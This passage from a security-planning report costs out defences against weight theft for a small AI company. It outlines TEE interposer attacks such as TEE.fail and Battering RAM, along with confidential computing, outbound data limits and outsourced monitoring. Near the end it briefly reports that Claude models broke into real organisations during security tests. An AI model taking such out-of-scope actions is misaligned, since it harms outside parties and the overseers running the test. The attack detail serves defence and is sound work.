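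The median American security analyst earned $129,180 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. Insurance, pensions and other benefits made up 30% of private employers' labour costs in June 2026, according to the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Pay made up the other 70%, so one analyst costs about $129,180 ÷ 0.70 = $184,500 a year. This is approximate because the 30% is an average over all private-sector jobs.

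The analysts also need software to collect and search the records. The available prices come from Expel, which sells monitoring as a service and benefits when in-house monitoring looks expensive. Expel's *Why building a 24×7 SOC is getting harder* puts a basic centre's tools at $200,000 to $300,000 a year, while its *How much does it cost to build and operate a 24×7 SOC?* gives $500,000 to more than $1 million. The lower range is the safer estimate for a company of Pellwood's size.

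| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Ten analysts at $184,500 each | $1.85 million |
| Tools | $0.2 million to $1 million |
| Total | $2.05 million to $2.85 million |
| Share of Pellwood's $3 million | 68% to 95% |

Pellwood's two existing engineers cost about $370,000 at the same rate. Even with the cheapest tools, that would leave less than $600,000 for testing, vetting, secure machines and everything else. With the most expensive tools, the centre would exceed the budget. These figures also exclude a manager for the ten analysts and the cost of replacing analysts who leave. Expel estimates annual turnover at 20% to 40%, so Pellwood would have to find and train two to four new analysts every year.

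With one person per shift, the analysts would cost about $920,000. AI tools that sort the alarms may make this more reasonable than it used to be, but an analyst on the night shift would still have to decide alone whether to cut off a customer. The full SL3 team of 24 would cost $4.4 million at median pay, and SL4's 100 people would cost more than $18 million. Both figures are probably too low, because people with experience of state attackers are scarce and can ask for more than the median. The best-paid tenth of American analysts earn over $199,850 before benefits.

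### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, an industry analyst and former security chief, coined the term "security poverty line" in 2011. Cisco's *Breaking the cycle of security poverty* (2023) quotes her definition: "the line below which an organization cannot be effectively protected". She divides what such organisations lack into money, expertise, capability and influence.

Money is the obvious constraint. In SiliconANGLE's *Expanding cyberattack surface from AI agents, models and rogue nations* (2026), Nather gives the example of a shop with a 1% profit margin, which would need more than $18 million in sales to pay for one analyst out of profit. Software companies usually have better margins, but a start-up that hasn't made a profit is spending its investors' money and has to justify every hire that doesn't improve the product.

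Expertise means having people who can decide what to buy, set it up and run it. *Security by Design Principles for AI Startups* (Krog, Hvass and colleagues, 2026), from Denmark's Alexandra Institute, describes workshops in which two start-ups tried a structured method for finding threats to AI systems. A developer at the first start-up already knew security and found the method straightforward. The second had no security expertise, and its team found the method complex at first, although an accompanying AI tool helped them get started. Two companies are too few to generalise from, but the free guidance was more useful to the one that already had an expert.

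Nather uses "capability" to mean whether an organisation is in a position to apply a control at all. A company that doesn't run its own network can't put defences in it, however much it knows or spends. Similarly, a small AI company that rents its chips can't move the cloud provider's servers into a separate room or fit them with slower cables. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the SL4 requirements for isolation.

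Influence is the power to make others change, especially suppliers. A large bank can insist on auditing a software supplier, but a company of sixty people usually has to accept the standard contract. This matters at SL3, where RAND wants every supplier who could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company. Pellwood can only choose a different supplier or join other customers in asking for better security.

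Small companies aren't always below the cybersecurity poverty line. In *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*, Joe Levy argues that some manufacturers with 200 staff are above it and some global corporations are below it, because most organisations lack somebody who can make their existing tools work together. Levy's company, Sophos, sells a remedy for this, but his argument fits Nather's four parts. However, Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022), in *Buying down risk*, name start-ups struggling to get a product to market as a typical case of companies below the line.

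Pellwood has some money, and its two engineers have some expertise. It mainly lacks the capability and influence needed for SL4, which it can't get by buying more security software.

### What companies spend on security

Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees spend less than a tenth of their IT budgets on security and often have no dedicated security staff, according to a Cisco guide. Levy estimates that fewer than 35,000 of the world's 359 million businesses employ a chief information security officer, though most of the 359 million are presumably tiny. Both figures come from companies that sell security products, and neither is precise. Surveys of security staff don't help much with budgets, because 42% of the staff in Crowley's survey didn't know their own centre's budget. Still, these figures suggest that Pellwood is far better equipped than most firms of its size.

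The best public figure for leading AI laboratories dates back to May 2024, when about 8% of Anthropic's employees worked in "security-adjacent areas", according to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The phrase may cover more people than the security team itself, and the company expected the share to grow. In 2022 Anthropic's whole security team was two people working part-time, according to one of them, whose talk appears in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people. The speaker guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that he had no well-calibrated estimate.

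Copying the 8% would give Pellwood five security people, just enough to staff one desk, while a company of 1,000 would get 80. A percentage is therefore a poor target for a small company, which does better to decide which jobs its few security people must do themselves.

### Build, buy, share, request or go without

A small company should keep a job in-house if it requires knowledge of the company's own systems or the authority to stop work. It should buy whatever gets cheaper or better with scale. Ten analysts who watch forty companies cost each customer about $46,000 a year, before the provider's other costs and profit. They also see an attack on one customer in time to warn the others. But each customer gets much less attention than it would from its own analysts.

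Larger organisations already divide the work roughly this way. In Crowley's survey, 67% of those that did penetration testing used outsiders for at least some of it. The equivalent figure was 60% for red-teaming, in which testers imitate a real adversary, but only 38% for monitoring and 20% for designing the security of the organisation's own systems. Most of these organisations have a security operations centre, so a company without one will have to buy more monitoring than they do.

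For Pellwood, the rule leads to the following choices:

| Capability | Build | Buy | Share | Request from government | Go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock monitoring | A description of normal activity on the cluster | Analysts for all hours | – | Alerts about exposed systems | Its own operations centre |
| Incident response | One person on call who can shut systems down | Investigators on standby | – | Help after a suspected state break-in | Full-time responders |
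| Adversary testing | Repairs to whatever the testers find | The testers | – | – | A permanent red team |
| Threat intelligence | Deciding which warnings matter | Warnings included with monitoring | Reports from similar firms | Warnings about state groups | Its own analysts |
| Staff vetting | Access decisions, and a way to report worries | Background checks | – | Advice on approaches by foreign agents | Government-style reliability checks |
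| Hardened clusters | The interface to the weights | Dedicated machines in a guarded data centre | – | – | Its own data centre |
| Secure premises | Rules for visitors and devices | Locks and cameras | Guards, with other tenants of the building | – | Servers in the office |

The "build" column still lists more work than two engineers can do at once. The interface to the weights should come early because nobody outside Pellwood knows how its researchers use the model. The build server for the grid operators' updates should come early too, because it needs protection against OC4 attackers.

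Managing a monitoring contract also takes staff time. WA SOC advises the contract's manager to review a report on incidents every month and to check every quarter which attack techniques the provider could detect. A company offered a low price should ask how much of the provider's time it covers. WA SOC gives A$40,000 a year as a typical starting price, which covers 200 hours, or less than four hours a week.

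A monitoring provider can also give attackers a way in, because its software often runs with broad privileges on the machines it watches. RAND's SL3 benchmark also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. Pellwood should therefore send copies of the cluster's logs to its provider and keep the provider's software off the machines that hold the weights. The provider will then have to phone someone at Pellwood to have those machines shut down.

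### Duties that stay with the company

Suppose the provider notices at 3 a.m. that 20 gigabytes are leaving the training cluster. It can't tell whether this is a theft or a researcher moving test results before a deadline, and if it guesses wrong it may ruin a training run that has cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Somebody at Pellwood has to decide, or must have written down in advance what the provider may switch off without asking. A guide to running security operations centres from MITRE (2022), a US nonprofit that does research for the government, starts with the same two needs: the centre must know what it is protecting and why, and it must have the authority to do its job.

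The company also has to make access decisions itself. A contractor can run the login system and close accounts on request, but doesn't know whether a researcher needs the full weights. At SL3, each new full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the security chief. Pellwood has no security chief, so one of its founders would have to approve each copy.

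Pellwood also still bears the risk of an attack. A contract may entitle it to compensation if a provider misses one, but the money won't undo the copying of a model or restore an electricity grid operator's trust. Each capability in the "go without" column leaves a risk that Pellwood has chosen to accept. The chief executive should sign that list and review it when the company trains a new model or wins a more sensitive customer. Otherwise the two engineers end up accepting, by default, risks they never had the power to remove.

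SL4 deals with this by giving the security team a veto over product and network decisions that would weaken security. Pellwood can't afford most of SL4, but it could give its engineers that veto without spending more on salaries or equipment. The veto would delay releases, and it will only work if the founders accept the first delay.

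## Renting secure computing

A small AI company's largest security purchase is usually its cloud contract, even if the company records it as a computing expense. The contract covers accelerators, but also guards, locked server halls and the engineers who patch the software underneath customers' systems. These protections are cheap because many customers share them. A post staffed by five guards at $60,000 each (an invented wage) costs $300,000 a year. That is a tenth of Pellwood's security budget, but only $1,500 per tenant when 200 tenants share a building.

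### What the provider protects

The provider is responsible for everything up to the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several isolated virtual machines. The customer is responsible for what it runs on those machines.

| Layer | Who protects it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and guards | Provider | A visitor reaches the servers |
| Servers, accelerators and cables | Provider | A technician fits a device that copies data |
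| Hypervisor | Provider | One tenant reads another's memory |
| Identities | Customer | A stolen password opens the storage account |
| Encryption keys | Customer, unless it leaves them with the provider | An engineer saves a key next to the file it unlocks |
| Configuration | Customer | A storage folder is open to the internet |
| Code | Customer | An open-source package contains a back door |

Customers often think the provider covers more than it does. For example, a cloud service may encrypt every disk by default. This protects the data if someone steals the disk, but the service still decrypts the files for anyone who logs in with the customer's password. The Government of Canada's *Security Playbook for Information System Solutions* therefore tells project teams to check with their security authorities before assuming that they inherit any control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1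 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is a longer checklist that covers 18 areas of security for companies that train models.

A better cloud provider can't fix security problems on the customer's side, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. RAND's experts thought even an amateur could exploit both. Pellwood's two engineers should spend most of their cloud time on preventing such problems.

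### Large clouds, rental firms and neighbours

Pellwood could rent from a large cloud, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or from a smaller firm that mainly rents out accelerators. The large clouds have bigger security teams and more experience of keeping customers apart on shared machines. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is also working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, on protected systems for running models. A smaller firm may rent its server hall from a landlord, in which case the guards work for a company that has no contract with Pellwood. Anthropic has warned that security varies among suppliers of new computing capacity, though this doesn't show that any particular small firm is worse. A firm that rents out whole servers can also avoid some of the risks of sharing them.

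Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe three positions from which an outsider could copy a model that is running on rented accelerators:

- **A neighbouring computer.** In an attack called TunnelS, a host that took no part in running the model read the accelerator's memory through idle moments on the connection. The model kept running normally.
- **A neighbouring accelerator.** Fast links join accelerators into groups, and another tenant's accelerator in the same group may be able to reach the victim's memory.
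- **A device on the cables.** In an attack called Hermes, researchers rebuilt a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between a server and its accelerator.

These attacks show what is technically possible, but not how often thieves succeed in real data centres. TunnelS requires control of a host's drivers, which a careful provider wouldn't give to another customer. Jain and colleagues also propose their own defence, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

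The simplest way for Pellwood to protect itself from other tenants is to rent whole servers. Its 140-gigabyte model fits into the memory of one ordinary server with eight accelerators, so the company wouldn't pay for much that it doesn't use. It should check that no other tenant's accelerators share the fast links.

CloakLM, a defence by Jain and colleagues, scatters and shuffles a model's weights in the accelerator's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. It needs no special hardware and ran at close to normal speed in their tests on Llama and Qwen models. But its designers aim only to make theft harder, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the host's operating system or hypervisor, or against a provider's staff who control that software.

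### How confidential computing works

A processor has to decrypt weights to use them, and at that point someone who controls the provider's hypervisor could read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hypervisor can't read. The customer also needs proof that it is dealing with a real TEE before it hands over anything secret. For Pellwood, the process would go like this:

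1. Pellwood encrypts the weights before uploading them. It keeps the decryption key on a key server that the cloud provider doesn't control.
2. When the rented machine starts, its processor measures the software it loads. The measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single byte.
3. The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The accelerator signs a report of its own.
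4. The key server checks the signatures, compares the measurements with a list that Pellwood has approved, and makes sure that nobody is replaying an old report.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
6. The machine decrypts the weights there and starts work. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to its main memory.

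Checking these reports from a distance is called remote attestation. It proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. If Pellwood approves a program with a flaw that lets users download the weights, the key server will still release the key to it. Anyone who takes over the key server can also approve any program they choose.

Accelerators have weaker protection than processors in one respect. Jain and colleagues point out that Nvidia's confidential mode controls who may read the accelerator's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators also rely on the processor's TEE for part of their isolation. If that TEE fails, the accelerator's protection may fail too.

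Secure computing adds a moderate delay, which Jain and colleagues, citing earlier work, put at about 10% to 20%. If all of its work slowed by that much, a company that needs eight accelerators would have to rent nine or ten. The figure is rough because the delay depends on the model and on how much data moves between processor and accelerator. Pellwood should time its own model for a day before signing a contract.

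Engineering time may cost more than the accelerators. Gekker and colleagues list key management, monitoring and the lack of a common format for attestation reports among the obstacles to using TEEs in practice. Investigators also can't simply look inside a TEE after a break-in. A small company will probably buy a packaged service, and should find out who runs the key server. If the cloud provider runs it, the provider's staff may be able to approve software that reads the weights.

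### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In 2025 academic researchers published several attacks on TEEs that used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server and one of its memory modules. Interposers already existed, but the new ones were cheaper than earlier setups, which researchers had estimated to cost around $170,000.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities developed the Battering RAM attack. Their interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It behaves like ordinary memory while the server runs its startup checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, allowing the attacker to corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The attack broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used TEE technologies, on servers with DDR4 memory, The Hacker News (2025) reported.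 Some of the same researchers had already broken AMD's protections with BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the newer DDR5 memory with an interposer they built for under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. The attack works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker can't read this text but can learn to recognise it. The researchers changed the server's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the memory module they were watching. They then built a dictionary of encrypted values and used it to work out a secret key one piece at a time.

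The researchers recovered the key that authenticates an Intel machine's attestation reports, from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign false reports for computers that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running work on an unprotected accelerator, by presenting a report from an accelerator in a different computer as their own. AMD's newest server processors have an added defence against earlier attacks of this kind, but the researchers also extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on these processors.

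Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM and WireTap, a related attack by some of the TEE.fail researchers, by pointing out that it had never promised its memory encryption would stop people with physical access. It didn't plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The company recommended a setting on newer Xeon processors that checks memory for tampering, which helps against Battering RAM but is less useful against an attacker who only observes memory traffic, as in TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because it hadn't promised protection against physical access either. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change the encryption built into current processors, so existing servers will remain vulnerable.

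The chipmakers' position is consistent with their technical papers, which had already excluded physical attacks. But many customers use confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the provider, whose staff can open the server.

### Attackers who can reach the building

TEE.fail needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system, but an attacker can use their own server instead of Pellwood's. They can buy one, extract its signing key in a private laboratory and sign a false report that it is a genuine TEE running Pellwood's approved software. If the attacker has also stolen the encrypted weights and can reach the key server, the false report will get them the key that decrypts the weights. The interposer costs under $1,000, so a criminal gang could afford the attack even with the price of a server added.

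Pellwood can easily stop this version by listing the individual processors it rents and having the key server refuse all others. Chuang and colleagues suggest such lists, and Intel notes that platform owners can use the certificates in attestation reports to show which machines they control. The list would be hard to maintain for a global network of thousands of machines, but Pellwood's might have four entries.

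The attacker then has to reach one of the listed servers, which a state can do by bribing a technician or getting someone hired as one. If the data centre is on the state's own territory, the state may be able to order the provider to help. So Pellwood should choose the data centre's country as carefully as it chooses the provider, and expect confidential computing only to delay a state that gets inside.

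Pellwood can still make such an attack easier to notice. Fitting an interposer normally means switching the server off, which clears the weights from memory. The server can load them again only after the key server releases the key. Pellwood can therefore set the key server to withhold the key after any unplanned shutdown until the provider has explained the cause and one of the engineers has approved the restart. This adds some downtime. It won't help if the interposer was fitted before Pellwood rented the machine, or if the person who explains the shutdown is the attacker.

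### Limits on outbound data

A limit on how fast data can leave works even if the attacker has defeated everything else. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the permitted rate:

*t* = *S* ÷ *r*

If a thief compresses Pellwood's model to 35 gigabytes and the limit is 10 kilobytes per second, copying it takes 35,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days.

| Permitted rate | Pellwood's model, compressed (35 GB) | Pellwood's model, full (140 GB) | Frontier model (2 TB) |
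|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 10 hours | 39 hours | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 4 days | 16 days | 7.6 months |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 40 days | 5.3 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 13 months | 4.4 years | 63 years |

A connection of ten kilobytes per second can carry about 80 answers at once, if each answer appears at 20 words per second and a word takes six bytes. A thief who used the whole connection to copy the model would block the real users, while one who used only a fifth of it would need about 200 days. If Pellwood noticed after a week of theft at full speed, the thief would have about a sixth of the model.

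RAND's suggested limit of 1% of the weights' size per year is far stricter, at 11 bytes (about two words) per second for the compressed model. Pellwood might be able to keep close to that limit while the model is unreleased and only six researchers use it, but not after 40 customers start querying it. The best time to set a low limit is therefore before launch.

Thiergart and colleagues make a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the last line of defence in their standard. They don't specify a rate because the right one depends on the model and the threat. They warn that the method assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A company can reduce outgoing data by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending summaries of results instead of raw data. Anything too big to send within the limit leaves on encrypted physical media.

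The limit has to cover every route by which data can leave, including backups and the logs that Pellwood sends to its monitoring provider. It also has to be enforced somewhere the attacker doesn't control. On rented machines, Pellwood can send all traffic through a gateway in a separate cloud account with different administrators. This gateway is software, so it is weaker than a physical cap, and the cloud provider's staff could get around it. A limit that the cloud provider sets on the speed of the network port itself is stronger.

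Limits on outbound data don't protect small secrets. Pellwood's training recipe might fit on two pages, and the key that signs software updates for the grid operators is shorter than a paragraph. Either would get out within seconds, even at the lowest rate in the table. The signing key belongs in a hardware security module, a device that signs files on request but never releases the key.

### Tamper-resistant modules for weights

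A similar device for a whole model would solve much of the problem. Gekker and colleagues describe one, called the secure weight module. It would hold the weights and do all the computing inside a sealed case, and outsiders could only send it questions and receive answers. It would have no operating system or hypervisor to attack. One area of memory would store the weights, and fixed circuits would keep them from leaking into the area that handles questions and answers. The module would also detect attempts to open it and could erase its secrets.

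No such weight module exists yet. A hardware security module performs a few simple operations, while a weight module has to contain a powerful accelerator, keep it cool and ideally slow it by less than 10%. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model's answers don't gradually leak its weights, although returning less detail and adding a little random noise might help. Specialist firms estimate that it will take another 18 months to four years to develop hardware that resists physical tampering by top state attackers, and the complete module is probably several years off. Pellwood can't speed this up, but it can avoid long contracts that would stop it from switching when the hardware arrives.

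### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published the most detailed public plan for stopping the strongest state operations as a draft in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that started in March 2025 and draws on about 100 security specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre firms. The web edition of the task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on June 4, contains 43 controls in 10 families, which add to a general catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency, NIST.

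The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange. Its main requirements include:

- **An isolated network.** Nothing inside connects to the internet. The weights sit in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single building and run only approved, signed code.
- **Special buildings.** The rooms follow US rules for handling secret intelligence, with soundproofed walls, normally no windows, and shielding against stray radio signals. Racks that hold the weights must weaken such signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.
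- **New chip features.** Accelerators must be able to refuse the host computer access to their memory, and must resist physical tampering.
- **Vetted staff.** Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and two must be present at all times.

A company can't add most of this after a threat appears. Builders have to put the shielding into the walls, and chip designers have to include the security features before the design goes to the factory. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings and chips already exist.

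Pellwood has no influence over a chipmaker's plans and can't pay for such a building. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars and government support. It proposes that the government own them, so a small company could only use them as a tenant.

It is unclear whether small companies could rent space in a secure site, because the draft leaves open whether weight enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings. If racks are enough, many small companies could share one site, but a requirement for separate buildings would exclude them. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify a site, but says it is unclear how much assurance that gives, so a tenant would need an independent check. MATS, a research training programme, says that Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier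 laboratories, so the first designs will probably suit large companies.

Companies that sell answers over the internet have a more basic problem, because the SL5 network has no public connections. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a model could keep serving users at all at SL5. Pellwood could perhaps store an unreleased model on the network, but couldn't run its product from it under the current draft.

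Outside classified sites, ordinary data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against stray signals, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. NIST released a draft on AI data-centre security in August 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. For now, Pellwood has to ask providers about their security directly.

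### Questions for a provider

A company of sixty people can't renegotiate a large cloud provider's standard contract, but it can send several providers the same questions before it signs and ask for written answers, which are worth more than a salesperson's assurances.

| Question | Answer that should worry the customer |
|---|---|
| Who owns and guards the building, and in which country is it? | A landlord whose guards the provider has never checked |
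| Will other tenants share our servers or accelerator links? | "The system keeps them apart", with no explanation of how |
| Which of your staff can reach our machines, and how do you vet them? | Nobody knows the number |
| Can the processors and accelerators run in confidential mode under keys that we hold? | Yes, but only with the provider's key server |
| Can you identify the exact processors that we rent? | Machines change without notice |
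| How do you clean a server's storage and built-in software between tenants? | The provider wipes only the disks |
| Can you limit our outbound traffic outside our own machines? | Only the customer can set a limit, in software |
| How soon will you tell us about shutdowns, repairs and break-ins? | Only when the law requires it |
| Which outside audits cover this building? | A certificate for the company's head office |

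A provider can answer some of these questions with an approval such as FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services, as long as the approval covers the service the customer is renting. The question about exact processors is a good test of a provider's technical staff, because they need to understand attestation to answer it usefully.

### Many companies behind one door

Renting also puts many companies' secrets in one place. To use invented figures, suppose 300 small companies each hold something worth $1 million to an intelligence service, and breaking into any one of them costs $3 million. None is worth attacking individually. If they all rent from one provider, and a $50 million operation has a 50% chance of reaching all of them, the expected value of the theft is $150 million, three times its cost. Pellwood could therefore lose its weights in an OC5 operation, even though no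 state would spend that much on Pellwood alone.

The provider can also pool its customers' money for defence. If each of the 300 customers pays $100,000 a year towards security, the provider has $30 million, ten times Pellwood's budget. Renting is still worthwhile for most small companies, especially as protection against criminals. But it doesn't protect them from a weakness in parts that every provider uses. According to Chuang and colleagues, TEE.fail affects nearly all commercially available server TEEs, so moving to another cloud wouldn't have avoided it.

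Running the model at two providers would protect Pellwood against an outage, but would also give thieves a second place to steal the weights. It is safer to run the model at one provider, keep only an encrypted backup at another, and keep the key server somewhere else. Pellwood should also keep the build server for the grid operators' updates away from the provider that hosts its accelerators, so that a state that broke into that provider to steal from hundreds of tenants wouldn't also get a way into the grid.

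## Hiring outside specialists and using AI tools

Pellwood plans to buy its round-the-clock monitoring, breach investigators and background checks from outside firms. Most of these services cost less than one engineer's salary, and a company of sixty people could have them running within a few months. They work well against criminals but much less well against a patient intelligence service. Every firm with access to Pellwood's systems also gives an intruder another way in.

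### Managed detection and response

In managed detection and response (MDR), a company hires a provider to monitor its systems day and night and respond to intrusions. The provider collects records from laptops, login systems, email and cloud accounts, and its software flags unusual activity. Its analysts investigate the flagged events, phone the customer about serious ones and can disconnect an infected laptop themselves.

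The American provider Arctic Wolf charges $44,000 a year on Amazon's software marketplace to monitor up to 100 users. Expel charges $88,800 there for every 500 cloud resources, such as virtual machines. In *How much does managed detection and response cost?*, Expel gives a market range of $10 to $30 per device per month. At the top rate, monitoring 60 people with two devices each would cost $43,200 a year, close to Arctic Wolf's price. Larger customers pay less per machine. For example, Longwall Security (2026), a British provider, charges £16.57 a month per asset for 500 assets and £14.08 for 700.

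At these prices a customer can't expect much attention. A provider charging $44,000 needs 42 customers just to pay ten analysts. Each customer then gets about eight hours of analyst time a week, and less in practice because the fees also pay for software, managers and sales staff.

The provider has to read logs from nearly every system and have powerful software on any machine it may have to disconnect. Pellwood's weights cluster is the exception, since it will only send out copies of its logs.

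MDR is best at catching attackers who use known malware or move quickly. A state intruder who logs in with a stolen password, works office hours and uses the administrator tools already on the network gives analysts little to notice. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Old records may also be gone by the time anyone looks. One competing service in Amazon's comparison with Arctic Wolf stores 13 months of data, so it would have no records from roughly the first four years of such an intrusion.

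Decoys make an intruder easier to detect. Pellwood's engineers could create a folder called "final weights" that no employee has any reason to open, or leave a fake password in a document, and ask the provider to treat any use of either as an emergency. Setting this up takes an afternoon, and it works against slow intruders because they have to look around.

### Investigators on standby

An incident-response retainer is a contract with a team of breach investigators, signed before the company needs them. It sets their prices and how soon they must start.

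Mandiant, Google's investigation business, guarantees a response within two hours and lets customers spend unused prepaid hours on other services. Max Technologies sells prepaid hours from $25,000 a year and assigns a lead consultant in advance. Arctic Wolf sells a $6,000 retainer that includes no hours. Its marketplace page lists a response time of one hour in one place and four hours in another, so a buyer should have the response time written into the contract. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises a free retainer from the security company Palo Alto Networks that gives qualifying customers 250 hours of help. The offer presumably helps Palo Alto Networks sell its other products, but Pellwood should ask whether it qualifies.

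The investigators' hours cost more than the cheaper retainers. The *Arctic Wolf Price list* (2026) on the British government's marketplace lists £220 an hour. A supplier's rate card there, *G Cloud 14* (2026), gives £1,750 for an eight-hour day, or about £219 an hour. Two investigators working for two weeks would cost about £35,000, or $46,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. They would need copies of disks, full logs and probably administrator accounts. Pellwood can supervise that access for two weeks, but should close the accounts afterwards.

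A retainer only helps once somebody suspects a break-in. Against a state, a company also needs a compromise assessment, in which investigators search for an intruder who hasn't set off any alarm. Arctic Wolf's *Incident Response Retainer* excludes these assessments from the incident that its more expensive plans cover, and Arctic Wolf charges for them by the hour. Ten days at the British rate would cost about $23,000. Of these services, only the compromise assessment starts by assuming there is an intruder, though it may still miss a careful one.

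### Part-time security chiefs

A full-time security chief often earns $250,000 to $400,000 a year, according to the security vendor Sophos. Small companies can hire a part-time one, sold as a virtual or fractional chief information security officer (vCISO). Consilien's *vCISO Cost & Pricing* (2026) gives a range of $3,000 to $20,000 a month, with most mid-sized Californian firms paying $5,000 to $12,000. Compass IT Compliance's *How Much Does a Virtual CISO (vCISO) Cost in 2026?* gives a similar range. Both companies sell the service. At $300 an hour, $8,000 a month buys about six hours a week.

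For that money, a part-time security chief would rank Pellwood's risks, plan the budget, question suppliers and explain the choices to the founders. The chief needs documents and meetings but no passwords, although a written list of Pellwood's weaknesses would interest an attacker. A part-time chief won't detect an intruder. Many specialise in helping companies pass audits, so Pellwood should look for one who has dealt with a state intrusion. A founder should still approve each new copy of the weights.

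### Background checks

A commercial background check confirms a candidate's identity, past jobs and qualifications, and searches for criminal records. In the United States, the employer needs the candidate's written consent. Pellwood budgets $100 for an ordinary check and $500 for a thorough one, but both prices are assumptions.

These checks are weak against a state because it can choose a candidate with a clean record or borrow someone else's. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American firm that trains staff to recognise phishing, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and his background check came back clean because he was using an American's stolen identity. When his laptop began loading malware, KnowBe4's monitoring team noticed and isolated the laptop within about 25 minutes. Monitoring might have missed a more patient spy,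 who wouldn't have installed malware on the first day.

Meeting a new employee in person before handing over a laptop would stop most schemes of this type for about the price of a plane ticket. It wouldn't stop a spy working under his own name, or an honest employee whom a foreign service later recruits.

The screening firm doesn't need access to Pellwood's systems, but it holds the addresses and identity numbers of Pellwood's staff. Intelligence services want such files. In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers whom US officials linked to China stole background-investigation records covering 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office. They used a login belonging to a contractor that carried out the investigations.

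### Firms that specialise in AI laboratories

Specialists in AI security know things that general security firms may not, such as how checkpoints move around a cluster or how a debugging tool can expose weights. The best-known specialist firm is Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which evaluates AI models and also tests and audits labs' security, according to Gekker and colleagues.

Irregular doesn't advertise prices. The nearest public rates, in *G Cloud 14*, are £1,600 a day for testing AI systems and £2,000 a day for AI consultancy. Fifteen days of consultancy would cost £30,000, or about $39,000. A leading specialist may charge far more and may have little time for a company of sixty people. Pellwood should use its fifteen days on the interface to the weights and the build server for the grid operators' updates.

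An assessment of this kind finds routes an intruder could take, but it usually won't detect someone who has already broken in. The specialists need designs, code and staff logins to do it properly, which makes their own computers worth attacking.

Specialists also make mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations in three incidents during security tests. The Record reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test machines with internet access, even though the models had been told they had none. The error didn't expose Anthropic's weights. Either company could have caught it by trying to load a public website from a test machine. Pellwood's engineers should make such checks themselves, whoever set up the system.

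### A package for Pellwood

| Service | Basis for the estimate | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of staff, laptops and cloud accounts | Arctic Wolf's and Expel's list prices added together | $133,000 |
| Retainer with prepaid hours | Max Technologies' starting price | $25,000 |
| Reserve for a serious break-in | 160 investigator hours | $46,000 |
| Search for hidden intruders | Ten days | $23,000 |
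| Part-time security chief | $8,000 a month | $96,000 |
| Background checks | Ten thorough checks and 15 ordinary ones | $7,000 |
| AI security specialists | 15 days | $39,000 |
| AI tools for code and alerts | Assumed | $50,000 |
| Total | | $419,000 |

The package costs 14% of Pellwood's $3 million security budget, and about a fifth of what the cheapest in-house monitoring desk would cost. The total is $789,000 with the two engineers' pay. Pellwood should try to buy all its monitoring from one provider, even at the combined price, because a second provider would need much the same access as the first.

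### Suppliers as a way in

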